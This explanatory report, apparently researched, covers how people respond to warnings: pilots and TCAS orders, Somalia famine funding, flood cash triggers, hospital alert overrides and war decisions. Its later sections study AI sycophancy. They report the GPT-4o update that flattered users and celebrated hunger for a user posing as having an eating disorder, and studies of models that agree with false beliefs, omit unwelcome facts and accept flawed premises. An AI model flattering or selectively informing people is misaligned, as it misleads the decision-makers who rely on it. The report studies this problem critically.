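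In August 2002, ICAO asked governments to act urgently. According to ICAO (2002), its training guidance had told pilots since 1997 to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but its operating procedures left them free to use their own judgment. The new procedures in ICAO (2003) require pilots to follow a TCAS order at once, "even if there is a conflict" with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Only a few other alarms, such as those for a stall or for nearby ground, take precedence. Controllers must not redirect a crew that reports it is following TCAS.

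One argument for giving TCAS priority is that its data are fresher than the controller's radar picture, as FlightGlobal explains. The controller also may not know which instructions TCAS has issued. But the rule would make sense even if controllers were usually better judges, because two crews with half a minute left need to follow the same source. The rule is still in force, and the Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) gives Swiss pilots the same instruction.

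### Whether pilots obey

Pilots do not reliably obey collision alerts, even though the rule is clear. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL (Europe's air traffic organisation) and IATA (the airlines' association), surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The pilots said they did not follow 15% of collision-avoidance orders. The most common reason was that they could see the other aircraft, but a pilot may be looking at the wrong one, especially at night.

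Radar data show worse compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. Crews were following only 38% of them correctly after eight seconds. That standard is strict, since a pilot who reacts in five seconds and accelerates as expected needs slightly more than eight to reach the full vertical rate. A second method, which allows for this, put the figure at 55%. In another 31% of cases, crews moved the right way but too weakly. By either method, crews responded correctly to no more than a third of orders to climb or descend.

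An article in *What's Going On Up There?* on the first version of the study, Drozdowski and Michalski (2021), reported that crews responded to 34% of orders by flying in the opposite direction. According to the revised edition, the strict method may over-count these cases. The newer method put opposite responses to climb and descend orders at around 5%.

Neither version shows how much difference the 2003 rule made, because there are no comparable figures from before it. They also don't separate out the cases in which a controller contradicted TCAS, which is the situation the rule was written for. But they do suggest that pilots need practice as well as a rule. TCAS gave an order about once in every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years.

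Manufacturers have tried to make collision alerts easier to obey. Airbus has one function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre and another that reduces the number of alerts in crowded airspace. In simulations reported by ICAO, a successor to TCAS lowered the risk of a near-collision by about 20% and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

### Somalia, 2010 to 2011

Famine relief had good warnings but, in 2011, no agreed response to them. In November 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecast that food shortages in the Horn of Africa would probably get worse, according to Global Issues' *East Africa Food Crisis 2011* (2011). Its forecasters and a UN-run unit for Somalia then warned that the rains of April to June 2011 might be poor and that this would cause an extreme crisis, and they called for substantial aid and large-scale planning. In March they warned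 specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), and the rains did fail.

Between August 2010 and July 2011 the two organisations produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), a study for the British institute Chatham House, found that funding still stayed below the level of recent years. The UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011, and in four more over the next two months. Donors had given $309 million by the day of the first declaration, and a total of $625 million a month later.

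Tens of thousands of people had died before the declaration. Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) reports an estimate that the famine killed about 258,000 people in all, half of them under five.

In effect the declaration was a trigger, but analysts classify a famine partly by how many people are already dying, at least two in every 10,000 each day. Much of the most useful help has to come months earlier. For example, agencies can buy animals from herders while the animals are still healthy, which gives families money for food and for keeping the rest of the herd alive.

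### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 donors, aid workers and forecasters, and his explanation is mainly about incentives. An official who pays for a response to a famine that never comes has visibly wasted taxpayers' money, and people can trace the decision to that official, whereas one who waits shares the blame with many others. Donors could also point out that in November nobody knew whether the spring rains would fail. Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) argues that donors should have acted without waiting for certainty, which is what the cost-loss rule recommends when the possible loss is this large.

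Alarm had also become normal in Somalia. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Forecasters who fear being wrong may add to the problem. A researcher quoted in Third World Resurgence found that forecasters tend to play safe, although that assessment did not cover the Horn of Africa warnings.

Politics made the delay worse. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the areas where the famine struck and had banned most large aid organisations. Donors had anti-terrorism policies to keep aid from reaching the group, and Bailey thinks these made delay inevitable. Access was an obstacle, but agencies expanded their work quickly after famine was declared, while al-Shabaab was still there.

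The agencies share some of the blame. Even as the warnings got worse, they kept asking donors for the same amount. In some agencies nobody knew who was supposed to decide, and staff who forwarded a warning by email could feel they had done their job. In neighbouring Kenya, agencies waited partly because they hoped for rain.

### The droughts of 2017 and 2022

In February 2017 the UN again warned of famine in Somalia. This time donors sent large sums within months, and no famine followed. The memory of 2011 helped, but so did better access, a functioning government in Mogadishu and the spread of mobile money, so earlier funding was only part of the reason.

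The next drought lasted longer, with five failed rainy seasons in a row. Analysts projected famine in two districts for late 2022. A large increase in aid that year helped to prevent it, but most of the increase came when the drought was well into its second year. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London later estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 alone, about half of them children under five. Donors acted before famine was declared in both droughts, which was better than in 2011, but aid that comes before a declaration can still come too late for many people.

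### How a pre-agreed trigger works

Bailey recommended that donors tie some of their money to triggers agreed in advance. A trigger is a threshold at which a warning automatically releases money or requires an action. Officials still make a judgment, but they make it before the emergency, when they have time to argue and nobody yet has a mistake to defend.

The United Nations tried this in Bangladesh in 2020, along the Jamuna river:

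| Part | What people settle in advance | Bangladesh, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What they will measure | Forecasts of the river's flow and level |
| Threshold | The reading that counts as a warning | A ten-day forecast of a severe flood to start preparations, then a five-day forecast to release the aid |
| Reserved money | Who pays, and how much | $5.2 million from the UN's emergency fund |
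| Planned action | Who does what for whom | Cash for families by mobile phone, along with animal feed and hygiene supplies |

The forecast crossed the preparation threshold on 4 July and the action threshold on 11 July. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 to each of 23,434 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better than the other households, had lost fewer belongings and had borrowed less on bad terms.

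This is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. It is still strong evidence that the payments helped. Because it mainly compared early cash with no cash, it is weaker evidence that the same $53 would have done less good after the flood.

### False triggers and missed disasters

Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice involves a tradeoff between missed floods and false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a river has four severe floods in 20 years and that each payout costs $5 million. A sensitive trigger catches three of the floods and gives two false alarms, so it costs $25 million. A strict one catches two, gives no false alarms and costs $10 million. The sensitive trigger costs $15 million more and gets help to people before one more flood, so it is better if that help averts more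 than $15 million of harm.

This treats a false payout as a total loss, which is too pessimistic when the money goes to poor families. If half the value of a false payout still does some good, the break-even point falls to $10 million. Aid workers call such actions "no regret" options, and Bailey suggests starting with them while the forecast is still uncertain.

A missed disaster can be much worse. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays governments according to a computer model. After the harvest failed in 2016, the model estimated that the drought had affected about 21,000 people, while the government counted more than six million who needed food. The model assumed a slower-maturing maize than the one farmers had planted. The agency corrected it and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money arrived months late. A fixed rule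 needs people who can notice when the measurement is wrong, and another way to release the money when they do.

Governments may also dislike triggers that work well. Bailey expects donors to resist them because they would lose some control over where aid goes.

### Hospital alerts that staff learn to ignore

People can learn to ignore a trigger that goes off too often. Hospital software alerts doctors when a drug they prescribe could be dangerous because of an allergy, the dose or a combination with another drug. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

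In a later American study of outpatients, Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged that about half of overrides were appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. That still leaves many that were not. As with any warning of a rare event, false alarms are common, and a doctor who has dismissed twenty pointless alerts in a morning has good reason to expect the next one to be pointless too.

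Repetition seems to matter a great deal. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders to doctors in a group of New York clinics and found that a doctor's chance of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one during the same visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have been more complicated in other ways.

TCAS has a milder version of this problem. Two thirds of its orders in the European data told a crew to level off, and many of these come when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly and one is simply climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height. But an airline pilot gets so few orders that obeying all of them is easy, and a false one costs a small change of height. A doctor who obeyed every alert would leave some patients without drugs they need. (Following a machine when other evidence shows it is wrong, known as automation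 bias, is the opposite mistake.)

### Why war is different

A fixed response works best when the event happens often enough for people to test the threshold for acting, when they can measure the signal, and when they can tolerate the consequences of acting on a false alarm. Floods on the Jamuna meet all three conditions. Near-collisions are rare for any one pilot but common enough across the airline industry to study.

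Decisions on war usually meet none of these conditions. Each crisis has its own causes, so there is no record to base a threshold on. Troops are easy to count, but the danger depends on what their leader intends to do with them. An automatic response to troop numbers would have mobilised Israel during several of Egypt's exercises before 1973, and sounded the alarm in Ukraine in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed forces and did not invade. False alarms like these cost far more than a payout after a wrong flood forecast.

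Unlike a river, an enemy can also learn the rule. It could keep its forces just under the threshold, or cross it repeatedly until the defenders were exhausted or changed the rule. And mobilising can cause the war it is meant to prevent. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on attacking quickly once Russia mobilised, which left very little time for diplomacy.

Some smaller decisions inside a crisis do meet the conditions. Israel could have had a standing order to wake the border troops whenever dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza, as they did on the night before the Hamas attack of 2023. The order would have woken the troops unnecessarily perhaps once a year. Hamas might have learned to exploit it, but each false alarm would have done little harm.

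A trigger can also require a leader to consider a warning without requiring military action. A government could decide in advance to send any paper from a devil's advocate, like those that went unanswered in Israel in 2023, to the defence minister, who would have 48 hours to accept it or explain in writing why not. The minister could still make the wrong decision.

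## AI models that tell users what they want to hear

A rule that requires ministers to respond to warnings is useful only if their advisors give warnings. Human analysts sometimes keep quiet to protect their careers. An AI advisor has no career to protect, but it may still tell ministers what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, because developers train language models partly on which answers people like. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

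### Agreeing, omitting and not objecting

Sycophancy can take several forms, and a test for one can miss the others. Imagine a president who is considering a naval blockade and believes that the enemy will give in within a week:

| Failure | What the president gets | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | "Yes, a week is realistic", although the evidence points to months | Ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite beliefs and compare the answers |
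| Omitting an unwelcome fact | Several true reasons to expect a quick result, and nothing about the enemy's food reserves | Count which facts the model raises for users who lean each way |
| Answering a badly framed question without objecting | A detailed plan in reply to "What should we do in week two, after they surrender?" | Put a false premise in the question and count how often the model challenges it |

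Omission is especially hard to notice because everything the president reads is true, so checking each fact would not reveal the problem. Suppose ten facts bear on whether the blockade will work quickly, four of them favourable and six unfavourable. Each favourable fact doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. A president who starts at 50% and hears all ten should end at 20%. One who hears only the four favourable facts, and assumes there are no others, ends at 94%.

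A model may accept a president's false premise because it failed to detect the mistake, rather than to flatter. Either way, the president gets a plan for the wrong situation.

### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's scores reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

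Many of these scores depend on human ratings, and raters often prefer answers that agree with them. In *AI Sycophancy*, Moore summarises a 2026 mathematical analysis that traces the problem to this bias, which training then amplifies.

Training can greatly amplify raters' preference for agreeable answers. In the standard mathematical model of this kind of training, the odds of an agreeable answer grow by a factor of r^k, where r is the raters' odds of preferring the agreeable answer and k measures how strongly the training pushes for high scores. If an AI starts out giving agreeable and frank answers equally often, and raters prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time, r is 1.5. With a k of 10, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, and the AI ends up giving the agreeable answer about 98% of the time. If raters had no preference, r would be 1, and training would create no bias at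 any value of k.

Real training combines many scores, some of which reward accuracy, so the outcome need not be this extreme. But a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

### How a model differs from an ambitious analyst

Analysts also learn from what their superiors reward, and some censor themselves. But an analyst can see whom it would be risky to annoy, whereas a model learns to agree from raters who have never met the president. The model will therefore tend to agree with whoever is asking, and could encourage both a hawk and a dove on the same day.

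An AI model isn't independent just because it has no job to lose. Its developer can retrain it, and a user can switch to another model or rephrase the question. If a model gives the frank answer 90% of the time and the welcome one otherwise, and its answers vary independently, a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting the welcome answer at least once. An analyst whose boss asked the same thing ten times would recognise the pressure and could complain to an ombudsman, but a model in a new chat may have no record of the earlier attempts.

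Sycophancy is easier to measure in models than in people, though. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the opinion the user expresses. They can't run that test on a CIA analyst, which is one reason the evidence on self-censorship is so limited.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

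Users soon complained about the flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it wrote lines celebrating hunger.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release specifically measured sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to reveal it, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the encouraging numbers over this vague warning from its own staff, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

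By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" in a post with the same title. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over problems of this kind.

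That account is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The incident is still good evidence that a developer can unintentionally make a widely used model more sycophantic. OpenAI caught the problem quickly because the flattery was crude and ChatGPT had a huge number of users. Milder sycophancy in a system that only a few hundred officials use might continue for months.

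### Flattery in personal conflicts

People may not notice subtle sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in March 2026) examined advice about personal conflicts. The researchers compared 11 models' answers to people's requests for advice with human replies to the same requests.

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on a Korean website, reports that humans endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time and that AI models did so 49 percentage points more often, or about 88% of the time. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead says the models were 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user, which would put them at about 58%. The Korean article's reading is probably right, because it also reports that one model reached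 94%, 55 points above the human average.

The researchers also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters on each post had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again.

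Users could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones, according to Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust*. One reason is that sycophantic answers can be worded in neutral language. When a user described spending two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, one model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. An intelligence briefing in the same measured tone could flatter a leader without obvious praise.

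### Why flattering advice can still help

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that pushed back, so their experiments do not show whether people would have done better without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no AI. The researchers gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Each participant faced ten of 30 tasks and first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model told to be more sycophantic. Participants then made their final choice.

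The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and overall it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with how widely choices normally vary. Flattery alone should have widened that gap. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

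Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected AI advice to push people further apart. The likely explanation is that the model supplied enough useful information, including some arguments against the user's leaning, to outweigh its bias.

Adding sycophancy made the advice less useful. The more sycophantic model was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user, and people who talked to it differed in their choices about as much as people who had no chat. Both studies suggest that a franker model is better, but a moderately sycophantic one may still be better than no advisor.

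The studies' findings also seem to conflict on what users want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattery. But the ordinary model already flattered people a lot. Users may like that amount and find more of it tiresome. If so, competition between companies would keep models about as sycophantic as they are now.

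For a political leader, the most important difference between the studies is probably how committed the participants were. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed a preference minutes earlier and had nobody to defend it to. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own past conflicts, where admitting a mistake is painful. A president who has promised the public a quick victory is more like Cheng's participants. Jervis would expect balanced advice to help an undecided leader more than a committed one. Researchers could test this by having some participants defend their first choice in public before they consult the AI.

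### How true answers can mislead

Other research examines what happens when a model selects the evidence a user sees. In a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, people try to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. They tend to test only examples that fit their first guess, so they can become confident in a wrong rule without finding a counterexample. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggesting that AI use can make this worse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the title of a post from this research: *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*.

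A separate team at MIT and the University of Washington simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each between a chatbot and a perfectly logical user. CyberPeace reports that some simulated users became more than 99% certain of something false even when the chatbot could only choose which true facts to mention. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic became falsely certain less often, but some still did. The simulation shows that selective truth can mislead a careful person, but not how often real users are misled, because they also talk to other people and read the news.

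The effect of standard models looks weaker in politics. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models did not change participants' attitudes on four divisive issues, but models instructed to flatter or to disagree sometimes did.

### Flawed premises in management decisions

Leaders often ask an advisor how to do something when the important question is whether to do it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested how AI models handle such requests. The researchers wrote 30 business scenarios, ranging from daily operations to company strategy, and gave them to four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test for sycophancy, they included a manager's instructions based on flawed assumptions.

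Some models challenged the assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. So an organisation that switches models may unknowingly lose an advisor that objects to bad instructions. The researchers also had people clarify vague points in the scenarios before the models answered. This improved the advice at every level of management, most of all in keeping to the limits the manager had set. But a clear request can still rest on a false assumption, so they recommend a separate human check for that.

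The study is small, and another AI model did the scoring, although the researchers checked its scores against human judgment. A flawed instruction from a manager is also a milder test than one from a president, because it lacks the secrecy and political stakes.

### How current models compare

Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest recent comparison, sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in their experiment, and they found no steady increase over time. Their paper dates from May 2026, so it leaves out models released that autumn. They also measured only the first reply, and a model may give way later if the user keeps arguing.

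The comparison mostly measures selective argument. A model could do well on it and still accept false premises, the failing that Ozturk Birim and colleagues measured, so a government can't use any single score to judge how candid a model will be. When the Science study came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to Fortune (2026).

### Did chatbots help lead the United States into war with Iran?

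In 2026 several writers blamed AI sycophancy for the American attack on Iran. The claim appears to come from *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*, an essay by Mohammed Omar published on the website House of Saud three weeks into the war. Omar wrote that AI systems had generated more than 1,000 strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, that "AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse", and that AI models had forecast that securing the Strait of Hormuz would take 12 hours. A summary under the same title adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the removal of AI safety guardrails in January.

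Vadrot recounts the essay's argument that models which learn to please their users reinforced the planners' assumptions, and that events then contradicted almost all of those assumptions. Vadrot does not identify the model that made the forecasts, the people who asked for them or the officials who read them. The number of strike coordinates shows that the military used AI to find targets, but it does not show whether AI encouraged anyone to start the war.

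Later versions add little evidence. Dawn's *Costly reliance* (2026), a newspaper column, cites unnamed "news reports" for the optimistic forecasts. Marcus's post *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, which he labels a "hot take", starts from a remark he overheard from a diplomat and adds that it is not hard to imagine defence leaders succumbing to flattery. AI Productivity's *When AI Agrees Too Readily* draws a lesson from the case "whatever the specific details of how AI was used".

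The military used AI before and during the attack. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it used Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before the strikes. The details are not public, though officials have said more about targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said the Pentagon relied on a system called Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. A simulated battle might influence a decision to go to war, but it is not the same as a forecast that a government will fall.

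To show that sycophancy helped cause the war, someone would need evidence that a model gave an optimistic forecast because of what its users wanted, and that the forecast then influenced the people who decided. A wrong forecast is not enough, because forecasts can be wrong without sycophancy. Many human experts, for example, confidently expected Kyiv to fall in 2022. Dawn itself says the models based their forecast that the strait would stay open on Iran's interests and past behaviour. That is an ordinary inference, and Dennis Ross had drawn much the same one from the events of 2011.

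Netanyahu's optimistic forecast and the reassurances from Hegseth and Caine explain President Trump's decision fairly well, without any reassurance from a chatbot. Trump discounted his own intelligence agencies, which had been much gloomier. According to Just Security, the White House kept insisting in the war's first weeks that Iran was close to breaking, even when intelligence contradicted it.

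Officials could also get the answer they wanted from a simulation long before chatbots existed. Vadrot describes Millennium Challenge 2002, an expensive Pentagon war game in which a retired general, Paul Van Riper, played an enemy much like Iran. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger and sank 16 American ships in the opening hours with a surprise missile attack. The Pentagon stopped the game and replayed it with a scripted American victory.

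AI may still have played a smaller role. Planners may have used a model to polish arguments they already believed, and a flattering model would have made those arguments look stronger. But a reader who commented on Marcus's post recalled asking the Chinese model DeepSeek, just before the war, how likely Trump was to replace Iran's government with one he could tolerate. DeepSeek put the odds at basically zero. This is a single unverified anecdote, but it suggests that chatbots' answers do not always support going to war.

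The best evidence would be the prompts and answers. Investigators could put the planners' questions to the same model, first as the planners wrote them and then without any hint of the answer they wanted. If the second set of forecasts were much gloomier, sycophancy would be a likely cause of the original optimism. Anthropic probably cannot supply those records. Defense One (2026) reports that the company had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that the military had used them to help plan the January raid on Venezuela.

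## How officials and officers weigh advice from AI

The CIA already uses AI in its analysis and plans to use much more. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports him as saying that AI "coworkers" built into analysts' software would help them draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

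It is unclear how independently the AI produced that first report. Defense One says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved. Ellis is not reported to have said what the report was about or whether anyone checked it before it went out. The subject matters because an automatic digest of foreign news would be a much smaller change than a judgment about whether a country was about to attack.

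Ellis also promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the part of an assessment a busy leader is most likely to read, so an AI that drafts them does some of the thinking. In *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes intelligence as leaders delegating their senses and sense-making to an intelligence service. When analysts pass part of that work to an AI, the leader is one step further from the evidence.

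Senior officials say that people will keep the final decision. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said the CIA would take "smart risks" with AI, but that "only people can decide which path to follow". Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI take over the first step from humans in some military tasks, while humans monitor it. The people who keep the final decision will still have to judge when to believe the AI.

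### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is more accurate than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of aversion from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment.

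*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites work showing that people rely less on an algorithm after they see it make errors, but prefer its advice to a person's under some conditions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, describes eight experiments in which ordinary people were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 70 national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than 301 laypeople did. But the professionals heavily discounted all advice, so their reason may have been confidence in their own judgment more than distrust of algorithms.

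### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wingtips and tail. In most rounds an advisor then gave an answer, and the cadet could keep or change their first choice. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the advisor as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

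The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These people had done the same task in 2022 for a study by Horowitz and Kahn, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. That study found that automation bias depends on how much people know about AI. People who know a little about AI can be overconfident in it, while those who know more tend to judge it better.

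The main results come from the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, and only from cases in which the AI contradicted their first choice:

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These shares cover all cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

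Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, far more often. The two sets of figures imply that the AI was wrong in roughly half of these cases (9.0/18.2 ≈ 0.49), so both groups must have rejected more than 80% of the correct advice they received. Algorithm aversion probably explains little of this. Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time for an AI and 6.1% for a human analyst, and the public's figures were also close. Most people seem to have trusted their own judgment. That was sensible because the advisor was right only about half the time, and the researchers gave people feedback on their answers only in the practice rounds.

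The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the advisor was described. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers called it thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they called it still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is true, but in the experiment the "tested" advisor was no more accurate than the other one.

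Kahn and colleagues infer that military education and experience with AI can reduce automation bias, but that reducing it does not necessarily make people accept more good advice. They acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more common, and were already better at the task, scoring 77% on the practice questions against the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but not for the different years or countries.

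### What senior British officials wanted

Future army officers identifying aircraft are in a very different position from ministers deciding policy. A British study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, came closer to the ministers' position. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes intelligence assessments for the government, commissioned it with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) first held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other government officials. They then gave 16 senior officials a simulated crisis about election security, with assessments based on the invented output of an AI system.

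The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they usually would those from other sources. They were all uncomfortable with models that could not show how they reached a result, and they wanted other intelligence to confirm the findings. They generally trusted AI more to identify what had happened than to explain why. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for drastic action. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it.

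No group of officials received the same assessments from a human source, so the exercise can't show how much of the officials' caution was due to the source being an AI. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. But their questions were reasonable, since they had no evidence of the system's past performance.

Hughes and colleagues recommend giving every official a plain assessment, with technical details available on request. They also propose basic training, short expert briefings just before major decisions, and a formal programme to accredit AI systems. Analysts would condense the technical measures of an AI's performance into accuracy and consistency, then combine those into a single confidence rating. A minister with ten minutes to read could use that rating, but couldn't tell from it whether confidence is low because the evidence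 conflicts or because nobody has tested the AI on this kind of problem.

Most people in the study thought a finished assessment usually needed little more than a note that analysts had used AI. The analyst who signs the assessment remains responsible for checking the AI's limits. But if AI shaped the central judgment and a brief note is the only sign of it, a minister who distrusts AI may accept the judgment as an analyst's own.

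### Blame for following or ignoring a machine

Leaders also have to consider who will be blamed if things go wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a judge whose algorithm recommends jailing a defendant. The judge may have good private reasons to think the defendant is safe to release, but follows the algorithm anyway because ignoring it would look terrible if the defendant committed another crime.

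Following a machine's advice can also damage a person's reputation. Studies have found that people often think less of doctors who use computerised decision aids. Whether a leader risks more by following the advice or ignoring it depends partly on who knows what the advice was.

Suppose a minister receives an AI's warning of an attack and cares only about political damage, measured in invented units. A needless alert would do 10 units of damage, and so would being caught unprepared, as long as nobody learns of the warning. Raising the alert then minimizes the expected damage only if the chance of an attack is above 50%. If the warning is on record, and being caught unprepared after ignoring it would do 90 units of damage, the threshold falls to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If a needless alert would also make the minister look foolish for acting on a machine's warning, and so do 30 units of damage,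 the threshold rises to 30/(30 + 90), or 25%.

The harm to the country is the same in all three cases. A written record can therefore make ministers take a sound warning seriously, but it can also make them act on a weak one to protect themselves.

### When hidden reasons are more persuasive

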